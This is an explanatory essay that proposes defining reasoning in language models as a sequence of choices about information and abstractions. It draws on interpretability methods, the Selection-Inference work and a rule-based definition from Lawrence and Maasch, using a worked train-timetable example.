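# Defining reasoning in language models as a sequence of choices about information and abstractions

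## What happens inside a language model when it solves a problem

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT writes its replies by repeating that prediction, adding one fragment each time. Language models now solve problems that take people many steps of thought, and researchers commonly call this reasoning, but they disagree about what the word means. Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an early survey, noted that the field had no clear definition and mostly used the word for informal inference. One way to make the term testable is to treat reasoning as a sequence of choices about which piece of information to use next and which abstraction to apply to it. An abstraction is a reusable rule, procedure or concept,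 such as addition or "the capital of". Comparing this definition with others requires some knowledge of how the programs work.

### From tokens to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. Each layer of the network then reads the vectors and adds something to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, since the layers pass results to one another only through it. The vector holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

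Attention heads do the moving of information between positions, and each layer has many of them working in parallel. Leaving out some scaling, the output of one head at position i is

h(i) = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all positions j up to and including i.

Here x(j) is the vector at position j, and W is a fixed matrix that determines which part of that vector the head copies and in what form. The scores a(i, j) are positive numbers that add up to one, which the head computes by comparing the vector at i with the vector at each earlier position. Elhage and colleagues stress that one set of matrices determines where a head reads from and a separate set determines what it copies. A transformer's design therefore includes a kind of information selection, but the positions with high scores are not guaranteed to be the ones a person would pick as relevant.

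The feed-forward layer follows the attention heads and processes each position separately (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this layer as a memory. Each of its units, or neurons, responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a stored vector in proportion to the response. In an idealised case, a neuron that responds to "Eiffel Tower" would add a vector that favours "Paris".

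After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. Because the vector is a sum, anyone with access to the model can calculate how much each head or feed-forward layer contributed directly to a token's score. This calculation misses the indirect effects a component has by changing the input to later layers.

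The matrices in this account are weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. The vectors, attention scores and neuron responses are activations, which the model computes again each time it runs. A researcher would study the weights to find where a model stores the procedure for addition, and the activations to find whether it has just used that procedure on 17 + 25. Researchers can read and alter both, but Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that a complete record of them is still not an explanation. Most methods look for structure in the activations, while some newer ones try to split the weights into separate mechanisms.

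### Steps inside the network and steps in writing

A forward pass is one run of the network from first layer to last, and it predicts a single token. The layers run in order (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 of them), so a later layer can build on what an earlier one added. Given the prompt "The currency of the country whose capital is Lima is the", early layers could add a representation of Peru to the running vector, and later layers could turn Peru into "sol". *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments on questions like this. In one by Biran and colleagues, early layers identified the linking entity, which would be Peru here, and later layers used it. Many wrong answers arose because the link appeared too late in the network. Feeding activations from later layers back into earlier ones corrected some of them.

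A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute in a single forward pass. A model can get around this limit by writing, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text works as an external memory. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", attention heads that read back the latest intermediate result, for example by attending to "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5".

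*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) compares answering at once with writing out intermediate steps on questions that chain facts together, such as who employs a given person's sister. For a question with k links, drawn from N entities and R kinds of relation, a model that answers at once needs either vectors whose length grows as Rᵏ · log N or a feed-forward layer whose width grows as N · R. With written steps, a single layer and vectors of length on the order of R · log N + k are enough. With four relations and five links, Rᵏ is 1,024, while R is 4. Consistent with this, a one-layer network without written steps lost accuracy sharply in the paper's experiments as the number of links and relations increased.

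Larger models face the limit too. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures it with a puzzle about star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. The prompt lists the connections and names the node at the end of one branch, and the model must answer with the first node on that branch. No local clue reveals the answer, so the model has to follow the connections along the whole branch. In one forward pass, a small transformer trained from scratch reached three steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 run with its written reasoning switched off, reached seven. These figures are generous, since the test counted any performance reliably above chance as success. Models that learned to write out the trace solved graphs of twenty steps, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

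This limit comes mostly from how models learn. Xu and colleagues trained each model on puzzles of one length and gave feedback only on the final answer. Saparov and colleagues had earlier trained small transformers on a mix of short and long puzzles, and those models managed at least 15 steps in a single pass. A network can therefore carry out a fairly long chain of steps that ordinary training may never teach it, and models newer than GPT-5.4 may manage more than seven steps.

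"Step" can thus mean either a result that one layer adds and a later layer uses, or a line of text. A definition of reasoning that refers to steps has to specify one of these meanings or allow both.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. Chain of thought began as a way of writing prompts. Huang and Chang reproduce the standard example, in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The prompt shows that two cans of three make six and that five plus six is eleven, rather than giving only the answer. Models that had seen a few such examples wrote out their own working on new problems and got more of them right. Soon afterwards, researchers found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" had a similar effect without any examples.

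Reasoning models produce this text without any such prompt. Developers train them mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reported that both models worked in plain language, without external tools and within the contest's time limits.

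Sixteen months later, the problems were much harder. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof by working with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

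It is still unclear what kind of process found the proof. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that its proof used many things people had already toyed with but had never put together. If he is right, much of the achievement lay in choosing and combining known ideas. But a finished proof is poor evidence of this, because it shows the successful path without showing how the system came to take it.

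### Circuits, probes, ablation and patching

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out this process by studying a model's internals. Its usual unit of study is the circuit, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines as the path through a model's components that computes some behaviour. To see how researchers look for a circuit, suppose a model answers "sol" to the question about Lima, and a researcher suspects that it identified Peru as an intermediate step.

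She might begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. She collects many sentences that mention capital cities, records the activations at the city's name in a middle layer, and trains the probe to name the country. Suppose the probe is right 99 percent of the time and returns "Peru" on this prompt. The activations evidently contain the country, but the model may still have reached "sol" by a direct association between Lima and the currency, which often appear together in text. Pan and colleagues report that one group found "shortcut neurons" of this type, which link the first and last items of a chain and skip the middle. The model could represent Peru because it helps predict other sentences about Lima, without using it to produce "sol". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude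 that probes detect correlations and should serve only to suggest hypotheses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats "features", the meaningful variables that researchers read out of activations, as hypotheses about what the model uses.

In ablation, the researcher goes further and blanks the component that seems to add Peru, then looks at the answer. If "sol" disappears, the component mattered, although blanking part of a network can also do general damage. If "sol" remains, the component may still have contributed, because other components can take over its work. Quanta Magazine describes cases of this "emergent self-repair".

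Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. For example, a researcher might start with a prompt that asks for the currency used in Lima. She first runs the prompt with Tokyo in place of Lima and saves the activations. She then runs the Lima prompt twice, once unchanged and once with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Tokyo run. If the answer changes from "sol" to "yen", that activation carries something that determines the currency.

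Patching the whole vector at the city's position copies Tokyo along with Japan, and a direct association between Tokyo and the yen would give the same result. To test for the country, a researcher has to swap only the part of the vector that encodes the country and leave the city unchanged. Geiger's *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability* presents the formal version of this test, which makes matching swaps in a network and a simple algorithm and compares the results.

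Researchers assemble a candidate circuit by patching many components in turn. Sharkey and colleagues list the usual checks on it: whether the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, whether it includes unnecessary parts, and whether it omits important ones. They also cite a finding that a circuit can match a model well on average over a set of prompts but badly on individual ones, so a circuit with a good average match may not show how the model solved a particular problem.

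### Why a benchmark score cannot settle what reasoning is

All these methods require an idea of what to look for. An operational definition supplies one by naming the observations or tests that decide whether a thing is present. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927, arguing that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which we measure it. On that view, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light signals are strictly two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains why few philosophers now accept this. If the test is the whole meaning of the concept, nobody can ask whether the test is a good one. For example, if reasoning meant nothing more than scoring well on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, a model that had memorised the answer key would count as reasoning. Scientists still use operational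 definitions in a more modest way, treating them as partial and provisional.

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to defend the claim that a test measures anxiety, or any other quality that has no accepted standard test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl proposed deriving many predictions from a theory of the quality and checking them all, including predictions about what the score should not track. They give temperature as a successful example. People first judged it by touch. Mercury thermometers roughly agreed with touch but gave more regular results, and once their readings also fitted into a theory of moving molecules, touch was no longer the standard.

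Benchmarks for language models often lack evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, 18.5 percent of which concerned reasoning. Where the papers defined what they were measuring, 47.8 percent of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong scores on established reasoning benchmarks had difficulty with tasks in invented languages, and considers weak benchmarks the more likely explanation. That argument depends on the paper's premise that reasoning requires abstraction sensitive to meaning. Someone who rejects the premise can say that the new tasks measure something else.

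A model could score well on word problems by applying arithmetic to the right quantities, by matching each problem to a familiar template, or by recalling the solution. Telling these apart requires further predictions, about altered problems or about what happens when someone patches the activations. Which predictions matter depends on how one defines reasoning. Under the choice definition, a model reasons when it selects information and an abstraction, applies the abstraction to the information, and goes on to the next selection. A stricter definition requires the exact application of rules, however the problem is worded. A more permissive one counts any intermediate text that helps the model reach a right answer. Some critics would rather not use the word "reasoning" for language models at all.

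## Reasoning as a series of choices about information and abstractions

The choice definition describes reasoning as a loop. A model has a question, any notes it has made, and the facts stored in its weights. It picks some of this information and one of the abstractions it has learned, applies the abstraction to the information, and adds the result to its notes. Then it either repeats these steps or answers. The notes can be text or activations that later layers use, so the definition covers steps inside a forward pass as well as written steps.

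In symbols, let q stand for the information in the question, Nₜ for the notes after t steps, K for the stored facts and A for the model's stock of abstractions. The information available at step t is

Iₜ = q ∪ Nₜ ∪ K

and one step of reasoning consists of

selection: pick sₜ ⊆ Iₜ and aₜ ∈ A

application: rₜ = aₜ(sₜ)

update: Nₜ₊₁ = Nₜ ∪ {rₜ}

The notes start empty, and the model can stop at any step. It can choose either the information or the abstraction first. For example, if it decides to add a duration to a time, it then needs to find a time and a duration, but it could also pick those out first and then choose among the few sensible things to do with them.

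This definition is attractive mainly because it explains how a model with fixed weights could handle problems nobody has posed before. A model that has 20 abstractions and takes five steps can choose among 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of abstractions, even before counting the different information it could apply them to. Nearly all of these sequences are useless for any given problem, so on this view the hard part of reasoning is usually choosing a useful one.

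### A worked example

A model might be asked, "A train leaves at 22:00. The journey takes 7 hours and the ticket costs 35 euros. When does the train arrive?" The question contains three numbers, of which the ticket price is irrelevant, and the model's stored facts include the length of a day. A model that has learned clock addition, which starts again from zero at 24, can solve this in one step. It picks 22:00 and 7 hours, applies clock addition, gets 05:00 the next day and stops. A model that has only ordinary arithmetic needs two steps. It adds 22 and 7 to get 29, then selects 29 from its notes and 24 from its stored facts and subtracts 24 from 29 to get 5.

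The model can go wrong in three ways. It may pick the wrong information, for example the price instead of the duration, in which case clock addition gives 09:00, because 22 + 35 is 57 and 57 − 48 is 9. It may pick the wrong abstraction and subtract, which gives 15:00. Or it may pick the right numbers and the right rule but apply the rule incorrectly, for example by computing 22 + 7 as 28, which gives 04:00.

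It is often impossible to tell from the answer alone where a model went wrong. A model that answers "04:00" may have added incorrectly, or it may have misread the 7 as a 6. A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning. A model that divided the price by the length of the journey would get 35 ÷ 7 = 5 and report that the train arrives at 5 o'clock. Both of its selections would be wrong, even though it divided correctly. Raising the ticket price to 42 euros would reveal the error, because this model would then answer 6 o'clock, while a model that made the right selections would still answer 5.

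### What counts as a choice

Here, a choice is a difference in the model's activations or written text that, if changed, would change which information or abstraction the model uses next. It need not involve awareness or deliberation. The model's own processing has to produce the difference. Editing the question also changes the answer, but it doesn't count as a choice by the model because it sets a different problem.

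David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that many questions about a network come down to "what does it know, and what does it use?" Selection concerns what a model uses, since it can represent the 35 euros without using them.

The train problem shows what a test of a choice would look like. Each combination of information and abstraction leads to a different answer:

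| | 22:00 and 7 | 22:00 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock addition | 05:00 | 09:00 |
| Clock subtraction | 15:00 | 11:00 |

Suppose a researcher thinks a certain activation carries the selection of the 7. She replaces it with the corresponding activation from a run in which the model was using the price. If she is right, the answer should become 09:00. Merely changing the answer from 05:00 would prove little, since random damage could do the same. Similarly, replacing the activation she believes carries the choice of addition should give 15:00, and replacing both should give 11:00. If random damage spread the answers evenly over the 24 hours, it would produce the predicted answer about once in 24 attempts.

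A similar method works for written choices. *Thought Anchors* (2025) replaces a sentence in a chain of thought, lets the model continue from there, and checks whether the final answers change.

Some philosophers would say that defining reasoning as a series of choices leaves out the essential part. Paul Boghossian argued in *What Is Inference?* (2014) that a thinker who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it, and must draw the conclusion for that reason. A model could choose the right numbers and the right rule without doing either. The definition drops Boghossian's requirement in favor of one that experiments can check.

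Researchers have made the same trade with "consciousness", a more contentious word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use the term "access consciousness" for information that is available for reasoning, speech and action, and take no position on whether models have experiences. They report that language models have a privileged set of internal representations that the models can put into words and use flexibly, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The choice definition of reasoning is more lenient, because it also counts selections in the automatic processing that the model could never report.

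Real networks also make choices less cleanly than the formula implies. An attention head can take 70 percent of what it copies from the 7 and 30 percent from the 35. Different components can compute the sum and the difference in parallel, with later layers determining which one is used in the answer. Usually one option dominates, and swapping activations will show which. If a model blends two options equally, there may be no fact about which it chose.

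In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence that models represent the kind of step they are taking, such as formulating the problem, breaking a goal into smaller ones, or deducing. They could tell these operations apart from the model's activations on held-out text, most clearly in the middle layers. Differences in vocabulary or position did not explain the result, and the same word had a different representation depending on the operation around it. When they stopped the model from attending to its earlier reasoning, the representation at the start of a new operation changed, so it depends at least partly on that reasoning. Showing that the representation also determines what the model does next would require swapping the representation of one operation for that of another and seeing the model's next step change to match. The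 categories are also coarse, since "deduction" covers thousands of different rules and the choice definition is about which of them the model uses.

### How errors add up over several steps

Separating the three faults makes it possible to estimate their combined cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model picks the right information 90 percent of the time. When it has the right information, it picks the right abstraction 80 percent of the time, and when it has both, it applies the abstraction correctly 95 percent of the time. The chance that a whole step is sound is

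0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684

If the steps succeed or fail independently, the model's chance of getting through a three-step problem is 0.684³, or about 0.32, even though none of the three figures looks bad on its own.

The calculation also shows how much each kind of improvement would help. Over three steps, the model's success rate would rise from 0.32 to 0.63 if it always picked the right abstraction, to 0.44 if it always picked the right information, and to only 0.37 if it never made a mistake in applying an abstraction. A benchmark that records only final answers would report the 32 percent success rate without showing which change would help most.

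The formula's assumption that steps are independent is a strong one. A model that misunderstands a question will tend to get every step wrong, while one that understands it may get them all right, so complete success is likely to be more common than the formula predicts. Models can also notice their mistakes. If a check caught and repaired half of the faulty steps, each step would come out right 84.2 percent of the time and three steps would succeed about 60 percent of the time. Checking requires further selections, because the model has to pick which line to look at again and what to test it with. Such checks are almost unavoidable on long problems, because even at 99 percent per step, a hundred independent steps would all succeed only 37 percent of the time.

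### Where the definition comes from

No single text appears to state the choice definition in exactly this form, but its parts come from several decades of work on problem solving. *On the Decision-Making Abilities in Role-Playing using Large Language Models* (2024) adopts a similar short definition from Wikipedia, which describes reasoning as "selecting and interpreting information from a given context" and drawing conclusions with the help of "associated rules and processes". This definition includes selecting information and applying rules, but the rules seem to come with the information, so the reasoner doesn't have to choose them.

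The loop goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s and set out their theory of human thought in *Human Problem Solving* (1972). In their account, a person solves a problem by searching a problem space made up of states and operators. A state is what the person knows at one moment, and an operator turns one state into another. The person looks for a sequence of operators that leads from the starting state to the goal.

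One of Newell and Simon's puzzles was the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. They asked people to talk while solving it and analysed the recordings as sequences of operators. The rightmost column reads D + D = T, so T is 0 and there is 1 to carry. A solver might then move to the next column, L + L = R, and conclude from the carry that R is odd. Or she might jump to the column O + E = O, which works only if E is 0 or 9. Since T is already 0, E must be 9. Both moves use the same operator, working out what a column implies, but the solver who jumps chooses better information and gets a definite digit.

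Newell and Simon's program, the General Problem Solver, compared the current state with the goal and looked for an operator that would reduce the difference. Programmers had to supply the states and operators for each kind of problem by hand. A language model learns its abstractions in training, and nobody has a list of them.

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) brought a similar loop to language models in *Selection-Inference*. They tested DeepMind's Gopher models on 50 tasks and found them fairly good at single inferences but poor at chaining several together. The largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6 percent above chance on the 38 multiple-choice logic tasks. Performance also tended to fall when a prompt included irrelevant facts, like the ticket price in the train question.

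Their remedy was to split each step in two. A selection module picks a few statements from the context, and an inference module turns them into one new fact, which joins the context for the next step:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ fₜ

To answer what Emily is afraid of, the system selects "Emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice" and infers that Emily is afraid of mice. The inference module receives only the selected statements, not the question or earlier steps, so it cannot ignore the selection and jump to an answer. Both modules are the same pretrained model with different prompts. When Creswell and colleagues let the selection module write freely, it often made up facts, so they had the model score every statement in the context and took the most probable one. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters more than doubled its performance on ten logic tasks and beat the 280-billion-parameter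 model answering directly. Later that year, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) kept the two-part step and the rule that the selector may choose only from the context.

Selection-Inference leaves out some of the choices in the definition. The prompt has to contain every fact the system needs, so no facts come from the weights, and the system runs for a fixed number of steps instead of deciding when to stop. It also doesn't select abstractions separately from facts. It selects a general rule such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" the same way it selects a fact about Emily, and the inference module then determines how to combine them. The experiments show that forcing a weak model to separate selection from inference helps it. It remains unclear whether a model without this scaffolding separates the two internally, and current models handle much longer chains of inference unaided.

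The emphasis on abstractions owes much to François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough training can produce skill at almost any task. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. In a December 2024 post about the ARC results of OpenAI's o3 model, he wrote that adapting to a new task requires a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program. He wrote that language models had long had plenty of these functions but couldn't recombine them, and that the o-series models had changed this.

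The second part of Chollet's definition is close to the selection of abstractions, but his definition applies to a system's performance across many unfamiliar tasks, while the choice definition applies to a single run on a single problem. A model that selects clock addition for its thousandth question about train times is reasoning under the choice definition, but it shows very little of what Chollet calls intelligence.

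Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, turned these ideas into a research programme on language models. They want to identify a model's algorithmic primitives, the basic operations from which it builds its procedures, and how it combines them. They compare the primitives to a vocabulary and the combinations to a grammar. Their candidate primitives include attention heads that detect a repeated word and function vectors, activations that represent a task the model has picked up from examples in the prompt.

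Their method starts with a library of primitives and a set of simple tasks that need them. Researchers then collect the mechanisms that carry out each primitive, study how these combine, and remove them to see what the model loses. Eberle and colleagues prefer tasks with several known algorithms, such as finding a route through a network of points. Breadth-first search explores nearby points before distant ones, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes. Because the two visit points in different orders, researchers can predict what the model's internals should show if it uses each algorithm, then check.

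In 2025 Eberle and colleagues considered it unclear whether next-token prediction on compositional data alone would teach a model to combine primitives. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) gives a partial answer. In a controlled artificial setting, next-token prediction was enough to produce reusable, composable components, provided that different data sources shared a mechanism. The paper also found that coding models represent the function a program computes, the programming language and the strategy as separate components that can be combined. Models that learned invented algorithms only in Python could use them in other languages. This is close to what the choice definition requires, because the model learned an abstraction in one setting and selected it in another.

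### Calculators and chess programs

A pocket calculator that receives "22 + 7" applies an abstraction to information and gets the right result, but it doesn't choose either one. The person who pressed the keys chose the information by ignoring the ticket price, and chose the abstraction by deciding to add. A definition that counted the calculator's part as reasoning would be too broad.

Search programs are harder to exclude. A simple route planner keeps a list of junctions with their distances from the start. At every step it selects the nearest junction it has not yet processed, adds the lengths of the roads leading from it, and records the results in the list, stopping when it reaches the destination. This matches the formula, except that the planner has only one abstraction to choose from. Requiring real alternatives for both information and abstractions would exclude the route planner,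 but not the General Problem Solver or theorem provers that choose among many rules of inference.

A defender of the choice definition should accept that these programs reason. Newell and Simon built theirs as a model of human problem solving, and it would be odd for a definition derived from their theory to exclude it. People who disagree usually have understanding in mind. A system might select and apply rules without understanding anything, but we can define reasoning without settling whether the system understands.

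Chess shows that a program can succeed while making few choices about what to examine. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recalls that in the 1990s it was hard to imagine brute-force search beating the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997 while examining up to about 200 million positions a second. A program that examines nearly everything has little need to select, whereas a grandmaster looks at a few lines and has to pick the right ones. Under the choice definition, Deep Blue won despite reasoning less per move than Kasparov. Reasoning therefore comes in degrees, and a strong result alone does not show how much of it took place.

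The same applies to some uses of language models. A system might generate ten thousand attempts at a proof and keep the one that a proof checker accepts. This outer procedure resembles Deep Blue, although each attempt may still involve a lot of selection.

### Whether "abstraction" is too loose to test

The vagueness of the word "abstraction" is a more serious problem. Quanta Magazine's article quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 warning about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs proving. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. A researcher who labels a group of neurons "clock addition" is open to the same criticism.

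For any answer, one can invent a rule that the model might have applied, such as "reply 05:00 to a question about a train that leaves at 22:00 and takes 7 hours". If such a rule counts as an abstraction, every answer from every system applies one, and the definition of reasoning excludes nothing. An abstraction therefore has to apply in the same way to many cases, and researchers have to specify those cases in advance.

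*Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines abstraction as a function f that maps a concrete problem c to an abstract description, and reasoning as a function Re that applies a rule r to that description, so the whole process is Re(f(c), r). In the paper's example, f maps 01000110 + 00011111 to "binary addition operation", and the rule for binary addition then gives 01100101. This cannot work as written, because the description no longer contains the two numbers to be added. Defining reasoning as a series of choices avoids this problem by keeping the information and the abstraction as separate inputs.

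Their test does not depend on this flaw. They measure a model's accuracy on the original problems, Γ, and its accuracy after they have systematically renamed the symbols, Γ_M. The difference,

Δ = Γ − Γ_M

is the model's memory dependence. If 0 becomes A and 1 becomes B, the sum turns into ABAAABBA + AAABBBBB, and a model that has grasped binary addition should still be able to do it. A fall in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a Δ of 0.4, which would suggest that the model relied on familiar strings of digits. Ma and colleagues found that commercial models and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters depended on particular symbols in this way, even when they wrote out their reasoning.

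A large Δ shows that a model depends on familiar symbols, but not which of the three faults caused the dependence. Ma and colleagues rename the symbols in the problem but leave the rule in its original form, so the model has to translate between the two. This extra step lowers accuracy even in a model that has the abstraction. Unfamiliar symbols may also cause mistakes in applying the abstraction. A Δ near zero is informative only if Γ is high, because a model that fails every problem in both versions also has a Δ of zero.

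Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead looked for evidence of reusable procedures in the training data. Ruis had expected models to retrieve memorised answers to the intermediate steps of a calculation. The team sampled 5 million documents from the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They then estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the models' answers to simple mathematical and factual questions. If a model looked up every sum separately, different sums should depend on different documents.

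For the mathematical questions, the same documents tended to be influential when the procedure was the same, even if the numbers differed. For one pair of arithmetic questions in the same format, the correlation between the documents' influence scores was 0.96. Between factual questions, the correlation averaged 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger. Part of the effect comes from formatting, since one pair that posed the same kind of problem in different layouts had a correlation of only 0.55. The average for linear equations was 0.16, possibly because the larger model was not very reliable at solving them.

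These models had evidently learned something they could reuse with new numbers. But Ruis and colleagues found no sign that learning from one kind of problem, such as linear equations, helped with a related kind, such as finding the slope of a line. A model can thus learn a real abstraction that applies only to a narrow range of problems. This is why later experiments on clock and calendar sums, where one kind of addition could serve several tasks, matter for the definition of reasoning as a series of choices.

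The expectation that Ruis started with still has defenders. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that reasoning models mostly perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Part of this disagreement is about what a model retrieves. The choice definition counts it as reasoning when a model retrieves a procedure and applies it to a combination of numbers it has not seen before, because the model has selected an abstraction, whereas retrieving a finished answer involves no such choice.

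Some abstractions can be traced to particular components of a model. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues) identifies attention heads in early layers that turn tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens relate to each other. For example, "lamp river lamp" would become A, B, A. Heads in the middle layers then continue the pattern over these variables, and heads in later layers turn the predicted variable back into a word. The mechanism treats "lamp river lamp" and "spoon cloud spoon" alike, as an abstraction must.

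It remains unclear how large an abstraction should be. Eberle and colleagues leave open whether the complex procedures that researchers find in transformers are themselves primitives or break down into smaller ones. Similarly, clock addition could be a single abstraction, or it could be ordinary addition followed by subtracting 24. The number of steps in a solution and any estimate of accuracy per step depend on how large the abstractions are. The choice definition can therefore be tested only against a stated list of abstractions, and two researchers with different lists will describe the same run differently. An experiment can still decide between their descriptions. If the model works in two steps, the number 29 should appear in its activations before the answer does, and replacing it with 30 should make the train arrive at 06:00.

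## Reasoning as the exact application of rules

Under the choice definition, much of the skill in reasoning is choosing well. In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Rachel Lawrence and Jacqueline Maasch (2026) instead require every step to apply a rule exactly, whichever rule it is. They informally define reasoning as selecting and applying sequences of rules to prior beliefs and current evidence, which produces principled updates to the beliefs.

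They wrote the paper because researchers often claim that models reason without defining reasoning, then treat accuracy scores as proof of it. They argue that a correct answer is a product, and that reasoning is a process that may or may not have led to it. Their first thesis is therefore "define, then measure". The second is that reasoning is a rule-based process whose rules a system can learn, and the third is that the validity of reasoning comes from applying the rules exactly. They offer the definition as a starting point for discussion and do not try to settle whether today's reasoning models meet it.

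### Beliefs, evidence and rules

In the formal version, beliefs are conclusions from the reasoner's earlier steps, and evidence is information from outside. A rule is any function that turns these into a new belief, such as a theorem, a formula or a policy. The reasoner's state at step t combines all three:

Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩

where B stands for the beliefs, E for the evidence and R for the set of rules. At each step new evidence may arrive, and two updates follow:

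beliefs: Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁), for some local rule r in Rₜ

rules: Rₜ₊₁ = m(Rₜ, Bₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁), for some meta rule m in Rₜ

A local rule changes beliefs, and a meta rule changes the rules. In ordinary logical deduction the rules of inference stay fixed, so the only meta rule is one that changes nothing.

Suppose a system estimates how late a bus will be. After three mornings its belief is 4 minutes, the average delay so far, and on the fourth the bus is 8 minutes late. If its local rule is the running average, the new belief is 4 + ¼ × (8 − 4) = 5. Its meta rule might be that whenever a delay is at least 3 minutes above the new belief, the system switches to a local rule that moves the belief halfway towards the latest delay. The system switches, because 8 − 5 is 3. When the bus is 9 minutes late on the fifth morning, the belief moves to 7, whereas the running average would have given 5.8.

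Lawrence and Maasch also give the definition as pseudocode, a loop they implemented in Python. On each pass, a selector function picks a local rule and the program applies it. A second selector then picks a meta rule, which the program also applies. A trace writer records the rules and the resulting state, and a stopping rule ends the loop, usually when the reasoner has reached its goal.

The selectors, the trace writer and the stopping rule belong to what Lawrence and Maasch call the reasoner, not to the reasoning itself. Their two definitions therefore differ, because the informal one includes selecting rules while the formal one requires only that each new belief result from applying a rule. The formal definition also doesn't include selecting information as a separate step. A system that ignores the ticket price in the train question does so because of the rule it applies, whereas under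 the choice definition ignoring the price is a separate choice.

### Valid and sound steps

A step is valid, in their terms, if and only if it comes from applying one of the reasoner's current rules to its current state. The reasoner must apply the rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A step is sound if it is valid and all its premises, including the rules, are true when checked against something outside the reasoner. If the bus was 18 minutes late on the fourth morning and someone wrote down 8, the update to 5 is valid but unsound.

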